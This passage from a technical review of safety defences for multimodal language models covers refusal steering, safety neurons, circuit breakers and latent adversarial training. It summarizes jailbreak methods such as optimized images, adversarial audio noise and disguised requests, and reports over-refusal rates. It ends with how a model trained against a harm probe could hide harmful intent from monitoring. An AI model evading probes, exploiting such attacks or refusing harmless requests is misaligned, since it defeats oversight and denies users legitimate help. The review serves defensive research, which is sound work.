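The harmful training questions were all spoken, yet the models also became safer on typed ones. This supports a shared refusal mechanism, though the vector came partly from a typed note. Ordinary fine-tuning on full answers reduced Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful responses to 19.7% for speech with a typed instruction, but raised it from 10.9% to 36.1% for text. That run used different examples, so the training method may not be the only cause.

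*SARSteer* reports that training Qwen2-Audio with RRS on only 100 pairs barely changed the attack success rate (51.6% to 52.4%), and suggests that RRS may need more data. The SARSteer method works with a smaller set, but neither paper compares the two methods on the full 700 pairs.

### Text, images and audio together

Models that take all three modalities need a safeguard that also works when inputs in different modalities arrive together. Pan and colleagues scored ten such models for average safety and for consistency across modalities, and only three exceeded 0.6 on both.

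*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) traces this weakness to the length of the refusal vector, which shrinks in the middle layers even though the modalities share a refusal direction. This resembles the pattern in Yoruba, where the signal can point the right way but be too weak to trigger refusal. The paper's defence, OmniSteer, extracts the shared direction with singular value decomposition, a method that can find the main direction a set of vectors shares. Small trained adapters then set how strongly to push each input along that direction. A weak signal can therefore get a larger push than a strong one, which isn't possible with a fixed vector like SARSteer's.

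OmniSteer raised refusal of harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2% while preserving general ability. But tests of general ability don't reliably reveal over-refusal. The defensive prompt that made Qwen2-Audio refuse 63.6% of safe requests only lowered its score on a general audio test from 7.43 to 7.31 out of 10.

### Information beyond the words

Most of these tests convert written requests to speech, so the harm is already in the words. They measure whether a model still refuses when the request is spoken, but not whether it detects harm that only the sound conveys, such as a threatening tone or a recording of someone in distress. Requests to imitate or identify a speaker raise the same problem.

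A representation that keeps the words and discards the voice could make refusal of ordinary harmful speech less sensitive to accents and noise, but it would also discard the evidence a safeguard needs when the harm is in the sound itself. SARSteer derives its direction from a typed refusal, and RRS selects features by their effect on a refusal word. Both can make a model more likely to refuse, but neither trains it to recognize which tones or sounds are dangerous, which probably requires audio examples.

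## Steering and strengthening shared safety features

A developer who builds a defence only for speech or only for images must start again with the next modality. Two methods from 2026 try to avoid this by acting on internal features that several modalities share. MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), the method in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, pushes activations along a refusal direction derived entirely from text. SafeNexus, by Yu and colleagues, finds individual neurons that respond to harmful requests in text, images and audio, and strengthens them. The SafeNexus tests include a direct comparison with ordinary safety training on images.

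### A text direction applied to images

The MARS researchers computed a refusal direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed requests, keeping only the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. They then asked models to describe safe and unsafe pictures from a collection called ViSU, and steered the activations with

h′ = h + α(h · d)d,

where d is the refusal direction scaled to length one and α sets the strength. The push is proportional to how far the activation already lies along d. With α = 1, a projection of 2 becomes 4 and a projection of −2 becomes −4, so the rule should amplify whatever tendency the model already has.

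In most layers of the three models tested, steering made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the text direction carries over to images. But at layer 10 of Gemma 3, the steered model refused 96.4% of the safe pictures. Safe and unsafe pictures both had large positive projections on d, and the rule pushed the model toward refusing nearly all of them. The modality offset caused this because, in this case, it points partly along the refusal direction.

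Without steering, Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of the safe pictures, so the offset alone doesn't make the model refuse. But a steering rule that treats any positive projection as a sign of harm misclassifies safe pictures because of the offset.

### Removing the modality offset

To estimate the offset, the researchers gave each model 128 randomly coloured images that show nothing in particular. The average activation for these images, μ, should contain the effect of receiving a picture but no meaning. MARS subtracts it from the activation for each new input:

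c = h − μ.

Suppose the first of two coordinates measures refusal and the second measures everything else. The coloured images average (5, 3), a harmless photograph gives (4, 4) and a harmful one gives (6, 4). Both photographs have a positive first coordinate, so the original rule pushes both toward refusal. Subtracting the coloured images' average moves the harmless photograph to (−1, 1) and the harmful one to (1, 1), so only the harmful one still has a positive first coordinate.

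The researchers measured the benefit with a separation score, which is the average cosine similarity between d and the unsafe images minus the average for the safe ones. The score rose after subtraction, but the increase overstates the improvement. In the example, the score rises from 0.12 to 1.41, yet the two photographs stay 2 apart on the refusal axis because the same vector is subtracted from both. Subtraction moves the zero point to a more useful place on that axis but doesn't strengthen the harm signal.

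In some models, MARS depends heavily on subtracting an offset to set the zero point. Without that subtraction, but with the rest of MARS in place, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures and InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9%, compared with 5.3% for Qwen3.5. Eight coloured images worked nearly as well as 128 for estimating the offset.

### When, how far and where to push

MARS leaves an input alone if its corrected projection is negative. Otherwise it keeps the part of the activation that lies along d:

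s = max(0, c · d) d.

To decide how far to push, MARS uses the average activations for answered and refused text requests, which the researchers also centred. The distance from c to the nearer of the two averages is r, and the final activation is

h′ = h + (r / |s|) s.

The limit should keep the activation within a region that the text examples cover. If the text averages in the example are (−2, 0) and (2, 0), the harmful photograph at (1, 1) is √2, or about 1.41, from the nearer one. MARS therefore moves the photograph's original activation by that distance, from (6, 4) to (7.41, 4).

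Because s points along d, dividing it by its length leaves a push of size exactly r. This size depends on the input's distance from the text averages, not on how harmful the input seems. An image with a corrected projection of 0.01 gets the full push, while one at −0.01 gets none. The method therefore depends heavily on whether the coloured images give the right zero point for real photographs.

The researchers choose the layer using a second set of typed requests. They compute three scores at each layer:

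- the cosine similarity between the original refusal direction and one computed from the new requests;
- the share of new requests that lie closer to the correct text average, calculated separately for harmful and harmless requests and then averaged;
- how far the harmless requests lie, on average, on the safe side of the midpoint between the two text averages.

They rescale each score to range from 0 to 1 across the layers, add the three scores and pick the layer with the highest total. For Gemma 3 this is layer 26, far from the troublesome layer 10. Steering at every layer instead of just one cut InternVL 3.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, from 36.5% to 18.0%.

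### MARS on images and video

The table shows results before and after MARS. The video test pairs unsafe videos with harmless-sounding questions.

| Model | Safe images refused | Unsafe images refused | Unsafe videos refused | MMMU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | – | 26.5% → 26.6% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 34.8% → 34.8% |
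| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 36.5% → 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 39.3% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 35.6% → 24.5% |

The video results are the best evidence for MARS, because the researchers used no video to build it. MARS raised refusal by 59.4 percentage points in Qwen3-VL but by only 7.2 points in InternVL 3.5. SASA, a rival method that trains a safety classifier on multimodal data, had a higher refusal rate in InternVL 3.5 (76.9%) than in Qwen3-VL (40.3%), so neither method is reliably better on video.

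The image results are harder to interpret because the models only had to describe the pictures, and a journalist or content moderator may need a description of a violent photograph. A better test uses HADES, a collection that pairs harmful pictures containing written cues with openly harmful instructions. The models already refused most of these, so the researchers replaced the instructions with a neutral-sounding one. On this altered version, MARS raised the refusal rate from 62.0% to 98.3% in Qwen3-VL and from 16.7% to 88.3% in InternVL 3.5. However, a guard model classified only 79.8% of InternVL's answers as safe. So at least 8.5% of its answers contained a refusal phrase but were classified as unsafe, either because the guard model misclassified them or because InternVL apologized and then complied.

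Qwen3.5's improvement came with large drops in accuracy, of 11.1 points on MMMU-Pro and 12.6 points on the related test MMMU. The researchers attribute these drops to modest over-refusal, yet the model refused only 0.6% of safe pictures in the captioning test. If over-refusal is the cause, describing ordinary photographs is too easy a test to reveal it.

MARS can only amplify a refusal direction that the text model already has, but even a poor one helps. LLaVA-1.5 13B refused just 33 of the 100 harmful typed requests. A direction computed from those 33 still raised its refusal rate by 32.1 points on HADES and 28.1 points on ViSU.

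### Shifts toward safety and toward refusal

Earlier work found that images shift activations the other way. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared requests containing a picture with the same requests containing a caption instead. They trained a probe on the caption versions in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, then applied it to the picture versions. It classified about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the shift pointed more closely toward the safe side.

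The repair, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift along the text safety direction and keeps the rest, which includes information about what the picture shows.

Both results can be right, because the direction of the offset may differ between models and prompts. Zou and colleagues studied older models and measured the shift from a caption, whereas the MARS researchers compared images with unrelated text requests. A developer would have to measure the offset for each model, but subtracting a measured average works whatever its direction.

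Correcting a constant offset may not be enough. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that non-text inputs also compress the distance between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction. Subtracting a constant can't restore that distance in the layer where it is applied. In the paper's experiments, however, counteracting the shift restored the separation, and the model recovered its ability to recognize harmful inputs as it continued processing them. The paper's method, ReGap, uses this recovery to decide how much correction each input needs.

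### Finding neurons shared by text, images and audio

SafeNexus works on individual neurons instead of whole activations. In this method, a neuron is one of the numbers that an MLP computes before producing its output. The model multiplies each number by a fixed output vector w and adds the results together. Yu and colleagues score a neuron by

|average value on a set of inputs| × |length of w|.

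A neuron with an average value of 2 and an output vector of length 0.5 scores 1. A neuron with an average value of 0.6 but an output vector of length 3 scores 1.8, because it changes the activation more.

The researchers ranked the neurons in each layer on 472 harmful requests and kept the top 3%. They then removed any neuron that was also in the top 3% for 1,000 harmless inputs, since it probably serves general abilities such as understanding language. They did this separately for text, text with images and text with audio, and kept only the neurons found in all three sets:

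shared set = text set ∩ image set ∩ audio set.

The image set might include neurons that respond to pictures of weapons, and the audio set might include neurons that respond to a particular kind of noise. Taking the intersection should remove both. The remaining neurons are also convenient to work with because a single change to them affects all three modalities.

To test whether these neurons matter for safety, Yu and colleagues masked them (switched them off). In Qwen2.5-Omni, this raised the average attack success rate on Omni-SafetyBench, Pan and colleagues' benchmark, from 29.1% to 45.2%. Masking the same number of random neurons raised it only to 30.4%. In VITA-1.5, the rate rose from 27.7% to 46.5%, compared with 28.3% for random neurons. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images and sounds barely changed in either model.

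The shared neurons also account for most of the effect of masking the full image set. On a separate collection of harmful requests with images, masking every neuron in the image set raised the attack success rate against Qwen by 29.4 percentage points, and masking only the shared neurons raised it by 22.4 points. For VITA, the increases were 17.7 and 16.8 points.

The random control is weaker than it seems because Yu and colleagues selected the safety neurons for their large contributions, so masking them removes more of the activation than masking random neurons does. A fairer control would mask other neurons that are equally active. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not change, though, which suggests that masking the safety neurons did no general damage.

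### The amplifier and the calibrator

Yu and colleagues strengthen the shared neurons in two ways. The amplifier needs no training and multiplies each shared neuron's value a while the model runs:

a′ = (1 + α)a.

They set α to 2, which triples the value. Higher settings made Qwen less safe again and less accurate. Because the amplifier multiplies, it can help only when an input already activates these neurons. A value of 2 becomes 6, but a value of 0.1 becomes only 0.3. MARS instead adds a push whose size doesn't depend on how strong the signal was.

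The calibrator changes the model's weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. The calibrator also applies a mask M that sets the rows for all other neurons to zero:

W′ = W + k(M ⊙ B)A.

Here k is a constant and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Training updates less than 0.05% of the language model's parameters. To produce the training answers, the researchers told Qwen that each request was harmful and recorded its refusal. The requests combined text, images and audio. The calibrator therefore mixes the two designs, because it learns from examples in each modality but changes only shared neurons.

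### A direct comparison with image training

Yu and colleagues compared both methods with DPO training on SPA-VL, the large image preference dataset described earlier. They used LoRA to train each model's whole language network on the public SPA-VL pairs. The table shows attack success rates on Omni-SafetyBench.

| Model and defence | Text | Text and image | Text and audio | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
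| Qwen2.5-Omni, no defence | 1.8% | 51.2% | 23.2% | 40.0% |
| SPA-VL training | 0.4% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 14.4% |
| Shared amplifier | 0.4% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 12.6% |
| Shared calibrator | 0.2% | 11.2% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| VITA-1.5, no defence | 10.0% | 46.0% | 22.0% | 32.6% |
| SPA-VL training | 8.2% | 44.2% | 21.4% | 31.6% |
| Shared amplifier | 1.4% | 17.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| Shared calibrator | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
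| MiniCPM-o 2.6, no defence | 10.4% | 59.4% | 60.2% | 69.4% |
| SPA-VL training | 7.8% | 52.0% | 28.4% | 51.0% |
| Shared amplifier | 8.2% | 29.4% | 8.2% | 26.8% |
| Shared calibrator | 3.2% | 7.0% | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Training Qwen on SPA-VL, which contains no audio, reduced the attack success rate for audio from 23.2% to 5.0%, lower than the amplifier's 8.0%. This may be the most informative result, because safety training on images evidently changed something the model also uses for sound. Channel training can therefore benefit from shared representations too, even though it isn't designed to use them.

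SPA-VL training had almost no effect on VITA, even with images. This is little evidence about image training in general, since SPA-VL worked very well on LLaVA in its creators' own tests. Yu and colleagues used one learning rate for SPA-VL on all three models but a different one for the calibrator on each, so the SPA-VL run on VITA may have been too weak.

The choice of test data also favours SafeNexus. Its researchers located the neurons and trained the calibrator on 472 requests from Omni-SafetyBench, then tested on 500 others from the same collection. In Qwen, the calibrator's lead is largest on requests that combine all three modalities, as its harmful training requests did.

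The lead in Qwen disappears on two collections that none of the methods had used. For harmful requests with images, the attack success rate was 11.7% with SPA-VL, 13.6% with the amplifier and 12.5% with the calibrator. For audio attacks from *JALMBench*, the rates were 13.4%, 9.7% and 15.4%, respectively. So the two designs are about equally safe in Qwen, the model where SPA-VL training clearly worked.

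The defences differ more in over-refusal. Qwen refused 41.3% of harmless typed requests with alarming wording when it had no defence, 42.0% with the amplifier, 41.0% with the calibrator and 49.0% after SPA-VL training. Yu and colleagues report no similar test with harmless pictures or recordings, where a method that strengthens refusal in every modality could do the most damage.

SafeNexus also carried over to video, which its researchers had left out of the search and the training. On the same video collection that the MARS researchers used, the amplifier reduced Qwen's attack success rate from 30.6% to 13.9%, and the calibrator to 16.6%. These models process video as a series of images, so it isn't an entirely new channel for them.

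### Does the choice of neurons matter?

If the shared neurons are especially important for safety, training them should work better than training others. In SafeNexus, the shared-neuron calibrator lowered Qwen's average attack success rate from 29.1% to 4.6%, while training the same number of random neurons with the same settings lowered it only to 21.0%.

Other results are less clear. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same neuron score on Qwen3-VL-8B, with requests in ten languages. Training the selected neurons reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to 6.2% when the harm was mainly in the image, and from 19.6% to 5.5% when it was mainly in the text. Training random neurons reduced it almost as much, to 7.7% and 7.3%. The safety neurons for different languages and modalities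 overlapped only moderately.

The choice of neurons mattered more in *One Anchor for All*, which trained the same model on English data only. Training the neurons it identified as shared across languages and modalities lowered the two rates to 10.0% and 6.9%, compared with 19.3% and 12.4% for random neurons. Shi and colleagues apparently trained on all ten test languages, so the choice may matter most when the training data leave some channels out. SafeNexus doesn't fit this explanation well, because its training data covered all the modalities in the main test. The training runs also differed in length, which could also explain the difference.

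*One Anchor for All* provides better evidence that the shared neurons play a particular role in safety. Masking them raised the attack success rate from 30.7% to 50.4% for image harms and from 19.6% to 51.0% for text harms. Masking neurons shared by the two modalities within one language, but not shared between English and other languages, raised the rates only to 34.8% and 26.4%.

### The dispute over shared safety neurons

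These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, who found at most nine visual safety neurons in any of ten models. Much of the conflict arises because the two groups define safety neurons differently. Yu and colleagues count any neuron that contributes strongly on harmful inputs but not on harmless ones. Li and colleagues count a neuron only if changing it alone lowers the probability of refusal significantly more than changing control neurons does.

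The two tests can give very different counts. A model the size of Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 of these neurons in each of its 28 layers, so the top 3% contains about 15,900 candidates before SafeNexus removes any. If refusal of harmful images is spread over hundreds of neurons, masking them together will have a large effect even when changing them one at a time has almost none. Li and colleagues describe visual safety as "diffuse" rather than absent.

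The groups also used different inputs. Li and colleagues used a neutral question, so the picture was the only sign of harm. In the SafeNexus search, Yu and colleagues added a typed warning to every harmful request, saying that the request was unsafe and that the model should refuse it, but added no warning to the harmless inputs. A neuron that responds to the typed warning could therefore appear in the text, image and audio sets even if it doesn't respond to harmful pictures or sounds.

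The masking results show that the shared neurons still matter without the warning, but these neurons may mainly produce refusals rather than detect harm in each modality. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that silencing neurons identified with text alone reduced refusal of harmful scenes by about 20 percentage points. Both studies support a refusal mechanism that text and images partly share, but neither has found a compact set of neurons that recognizes harm across modalities.

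The amplifier's success suggests that many harmful images activate this mechanism weakly, since amplifying an absent signal would have no effect. But the Omni-SafetyBench pictures in this test include written keywords, which models can process much as they process typed text, so the result may not hold for photographs without words.

Adding the same warning to the harmless inputs would help show whether the shared neurons respond to harm, because neurons that respond only to the warning would drop out of the shared set. Yu and colleagues chose not to do this, arguing that a warning would activate the safety mechanism on harmless requests and make them unsuitable as a control. They also argue that harmful requests designed to avoid refusal may not activate the safety neurons without a warning. If the shared set remained after this stricter test, developers could use it to detect harm as well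 as to strengthen refusal. If it didn't, they would need a separate way to recognize harmful images and sounds.

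## Training the internal representation with circuit breakers

MMAligner and SafeNexus make refusal more likely. Circuit breakers instead disrupt the activations that a model needs to write a harmful answer, so the answer breaks down even if the model never refuses. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced the method. (The ShiftDC method comes from a different Zou and colleagues.)

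The argument for circuit breakers is that a harmful request can arrive in countless forms, but all of them must lead to much the same harmful answer. To train a model to disrupt the process that produces the answer, developers need examples of harmful answers but not of every input that could trigger them. That would remove the main weakness of channel training, which can't cover channels that nobody has thought of.

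### How representation rerouting works

The main version of the method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of examples. The harmful set contains harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safety training. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most harmful requests, so a request in the harmful set could activate refusal instead of the process that Zou and colleagues wanted to disrupt. They therefore included harmful answers without the requests that prompted them. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would not damage the model's ability to refuse.

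Training compares a frozen copy of the original model with the copy being trained. If h is the original model's activation for an example and h′ is the trained copy's, the two losses are

harmful loss = max(0, cos(h, h′))

retain loss = |h − h′|.

The harmful loss falls as the new activation turns away from the original one, and reaches zero when they are at right angles. The retain loss penalizes any change in the activations for harmless examples. At step t out of T, the total is

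α(1 − t/2T) × harmful loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss.

For Llama-3, α was 10, so the weight on the loss for disrupting harmful activations started at 10, fell to 7.5 halfway through training, and ended at 5. Over the same period, the weight on the loss for preserving harmless activations rose from 0 to 2.5 and then to 5.

Suppose that halfway through training, a harmful activation has moved from (3, 4) to (4, 3), and a harmless one from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4). The cosine similarity between the harmful activation's original and current values is 24/25, or 0.96, and the harmless activation has moved by 0.5. The total loss is 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45. If further training turns the harmful activation to (4, −3), its loss drops to zero and the total to 1.25. Turning it further, to (−3, −4), would not reduce the loss any more.

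Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3 and trained for 150 steps, which took about 20 minutes on one GPU. Across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B. Scores on general ability fell by less than 1%.

### Does the harmful answer look the same from every channel?

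Circuit breakers require developers to list harmful outputs instead of harmful inputs. Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time and found that protection against other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the training examples. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, carried over better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

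Some harmful outputs also look harmless without the input. The answer to "Who is this?" may be a name, which violates privacy only if the question came with a stranger's photograph. Training on obviously harmful text is unlikely to teach the model to disrupt that answer. Encoded answers could cause a different problem, because models often don't map encoded text into the shared concept space.

*HARC* provides some support for acting on the answer. It tracked the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B under three kinds of attack. When an attack reworded the request, the harm signal was missing from the prompt but strong while the model wrote the answer. When an attack disguised the request as program code, both signals were missing from the prompt and only moderate during the answer. A safeguard on the answer can therefore catch harm that a check on the prompt misses, but the signal may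 be weaker when the input is disguised.

### Results in six languages

Zou and colleagues translated harmful requests into six languages and translated the answers back into English for scoring. The training data appears to be entirely English. The table shows attack success rates before and after training.

| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 50.7% → 7.4% | 24.8% → 3.3% |
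| Italian | 50.7% → 6.6% | 26.6% → 3.7% |
| Ukrainian | 50.7% → 9.1% | 21.1% → 3.3% |
| Thai | 31.2% → 12.8% | 22.4% → 2.9% |
| Guarani | 14.5% → 4.1% | 16.2% → 5.0% |
| Zulu | 6.6% → 3.7% | 4.6% → 2.9% |

The protection carried over well to Mandarin, Italian and Ukrainian, but less well to Thai in Mistral. The original models rarely gave harmful answers in Zulu, probably because their Zulu was very poor, so the Zulu results are weak evidence of what circuit breakers would do in a model that is proficient in the language.

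Another reason for caution is that *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found only a weak link between prompts in low-resource languages and a model's English safety representation. This weakness may not fully apply to circuit breakers, because they also act on the model's answers.

Other kinds of safety training can also carry over between languages. Zou and colleagues compared their Mistral model with R2D2, an earlier version of Mistral trained to refuse despite adversarial text in the prompt. R2D2's average attack success rate across the six languages was 4.7%, compared with 7.3% for circuit breakers. But R2D2 lost much more general ability, scoring 6.00 out of 10 for conversation compared with 7.53 for circuit breakers.

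### Results with images

For images, Zou and colleagues tested LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B on 133 harmful combinations of an image and a request. They also optimized images to make the model comply, and compared circuit breakers with a prompt telling the model to refuse unsafe requests.

| Version | Ordinary images | Optimized images |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.4% | 91.0% |
| With safety prompt | 12.0% | 96.2% |
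| With circuit breakers | 2.3% | 14.3% |

The safety prompt worked fairly well on ordinary images but failed completely on optimized ones. Circuit breakers reduced harmful answers to 3 of 133 on ordinary images and 19 of 133 on optimized ones. Scores on two tests of general image understanding stayed within 0.5 points of the original, but neither test was designed to measure how often the model refuses harmless pictures that look dangerous.

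These results don't show that protection learned from text carries over to images, because the training mix also included synthetic multimodal examples. The researchers made these by having a model describe ordinary photographs, then having an uncensored language model write related harmful requests and answers. Training alternated between text and multimodal examples. The photographs were not chosen for being harmful, so the model still had to handle new kinds of images in the test. The image encoder and connector stayed fixed, so the improvement came only from changes to the language model.

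### From text training to optimized images

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, provide a cleaner test of transfer from text to images. They trained circuit breakers on text alone in Chameleon-7B, which turns images into tokens and processes them in the same sequence as words. They then tested the model on 80 harmful requests with optimized images.

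Images each optimized for a single request succeeded about 70% of the time against the unprotected model. Circuit breakers cut that rate to 0.0% for one version of the attack and 3.8% for another. For images optimized to work with many requests, the success rate was 72.5% without circuit breakers and up to 10.0% with them. The success rate of optimized text fell from 63.8% to 10.0%, so the protection was no weaker against images than against text, the channel it was trained on.

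This is strong evidence that the defence can withstand disturbances from another modality. It is weaker evidence about harmful images, because Rando and colleagues used only requests whose harm was fully stated in text, and added the image to break the model's refusal. They did not test photographs that make a harmless-sounding question dangerous.

Chameleon may also be an unusually favourable case. Its developers trained it on images and text together from the start, so its modalities may share more of their representation than those of models that add an image encoder later. It was already very cautious before circuit-breaker training, often refusing harmless requests.

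The protected model often produced gibberish, which the automatic judges sometimes misclassified as harmful. Rando and colleagues therefore did not count answers with more than 15 special characters as successful attacks. Under the attack with optimized text, the model refused 37.5% of requests and gave harmful answers to 10.0%, so at least half of its responses were neither. Gibberish is a safe response to a harmful request, but a user who receives it after a harmless request gets no help and no explanation.

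### Latent adversarial training and audio

Latent adversarial training also changes how a model responds to its own activations. Instead of scrambling harmful ones, it trains the model to refuse even when something pushes its activations toward compliance. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps. They first find the small change δ to the activations that makes a harmful answer most likely, with a limit on its length. They then update the model to make a refusal likely despite that change:

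minimize L(refusal | h + δ), where δ minimizes L(harmful answer | h + δ) and |δ| ≤ ε.

Here L is high when the model assigns a low probability to the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with similar changes to the input vectors and tested it on Llama-3-8B. Attacks that supplied the opening words of the model's answer succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after the adversarial version. For attacks using optimized text, the rates were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, although its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama-2, the method did about as well as R2D2's training with more than 700 times fewer passes through the model. Working by hand, the researchers still found prompts that got past it.

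Sheshadri and colleagues tested only text, but in principle the change δ could imitate the shift that an image or recording causes, so training on text might prepare a model for channels it has never received. However, that shift may be larger than the limit ε, or point in a direction that the search for δ does not cover.

*Rebellion* (Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) applies a closely related method to speech. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio to reason about safety before answering, while perturbing its activations in the way that most increased the safety loss. The table compares this with the same training without the perturbation.

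| Spoken requests | Ordinary safety training | Rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded | 50.6% | 0% |
| With 3 seconds of optimized noise | 26.3% | 1.3% |
| With 12 seconds of optimized noise | 90.0% | 32.5% |

A change ten times larger raised the rate for 3 seconds of noise to 28.8% and reduced accuracy on biology questions from 46.1% to 38.7%. Huang and colleagues' accuracy tests covered mathematics and biology, so they don't show whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers also trained on spoken requests, so the results don't show that training on text would have protected speech input.

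Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, found that successful audio attacks often leave information about the risk readable in the middle layers, but that later layers fail to turn it into a refusal. Their defence uses that information to detect risky inputs, then switches on small trained modules in the later layers. It leaves the model's activations unchanged for inputs that seem safe. Across six audio models and three sets of attacks, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%, with a slight increase in over-refusal. This fits the view that many audio failures occur after the model has represented the harm.

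### Later tests of robustness and over-refusal

Stronger attacks have since shown that circuit breakers are considerably less robust than the first results suggested. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the public circuit-breaker versions of Mistral and Llama-3 on direct requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Even without a special attack, both models gave harmful answers to 13.4% of the requests. Zou and colleagues had reported 4.9% for Mistral and 1.2% for Llama-3 in the original paper, though the two tests may have used different selections of HarmBench requests.

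Over-refusal was also a larger problem than the original tests suggested. When Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3 on 500 ordinary user requests, its refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% with circuit breakers. Yousefpour and colleagues used harmless requests that resemble attacks, and the share that Llama-3 answered fell from 92.0% to 52.4%. The share hardly changed on XSTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but the model had trained on those examples because XSTest was part of the original retain set.

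The retain set seems to matter a great deal. When Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 on different data, it answered 89.2% of the harmless requests that resemble attacks. Its average attack success rate was 8.6%, close to the public version's 8.0%.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *X-Boundary* that over-refusal occurs because borderline requests produce activations close to those for harmful ones. For example, training that scrambles the activations for harmful requests about an illegal drug also disrupts those for a harmless question about the drug's health effects. X-Boundary adds a third loss that pushes the two groups of activations apart. The table shows results for attacks spread over several conversation turns and over-refusal averaged over four tests.

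| Model | Measure | Original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Attack success | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Over-refusal | 9.4% | 34.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success | 76.0% | 15.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Over-refusal | 8.2% | 31.1% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Attack success | 70.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Over-refusal | 12.1% | 45.6% | 19.8% |

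X-Boundary kept nearly all of the protection and removed most of the added over-refusal. If Lu and colleagues are right about the cause, circuit breakers should cause more over-refusal in channels where harmful and harmless inputs are harder to separate, such as Amharic text. An English retain set might not prevent this.

Audio results also support choosing harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. Before testing RRS, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen-Audio to start its answers with a refusal word for harmful spoken questions and a normal opening for harmless ones. The model refused 18.1% of harmless test questions when the harmless training questions were unrelated to the harmful ones, and 7.8% when they were worded similarly. However, the similarly worded questions also raised the attack success rate for speech with a typed instruction from 2.1% to 7.6%.

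### Successors

RepBend, proposed by Yousefpour and colleagues, pushes harmful activations away from their original positions and makes them more similar to one another, which encourages consistent refusals instead of gibberish. Attacks on Llama-3 trained with RepBend succeeded 3.1% of the time on average, compared with 8.0% for the public circuit-breaker version, and the RepBend model answered 89.2% of harmless requests that resemble attacks. But the results depended on careful tuning, and further training on harmful data brought the harmful behaviour back.

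*HARC* trains the harm and refusal signals to appear together, both at the end of the prompt and during the answer. If p is the cosine similarity between an activation and one of these directions, the loss for a harmful prompt is

max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal)),

where m is the similarity that training aims for. If m is 0.5 and a disguised request has similarities of 0.4 for harm and −0.1 for refusal, the loss is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, most of it from the missing refusal signal. The method reduced average attack success by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the trained models refused fewer harmless requests than the originals.

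*RefusalGuard* (2026) presents a method meant to preserve a model's existing safety representation while developers fine-tune the model for something else. This could help when they add a new channel, since training a model on images or audio can weaken refusals it already had. The main tests of RepBend and *HARC* used only text, so it is unknown whether their improvements over circuit breakers extend to other modalities.

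### Changing the signal without changing the behaviour

A model trained on an internal signal may learn to change the signal while keeping the behaviour. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever a fixed probe detects harm. The model could learn to represent the same information in a direction the probe doesn't measure, and continue to give harmful answers. The training loss would fall, and the probe would become useless for monitoring.

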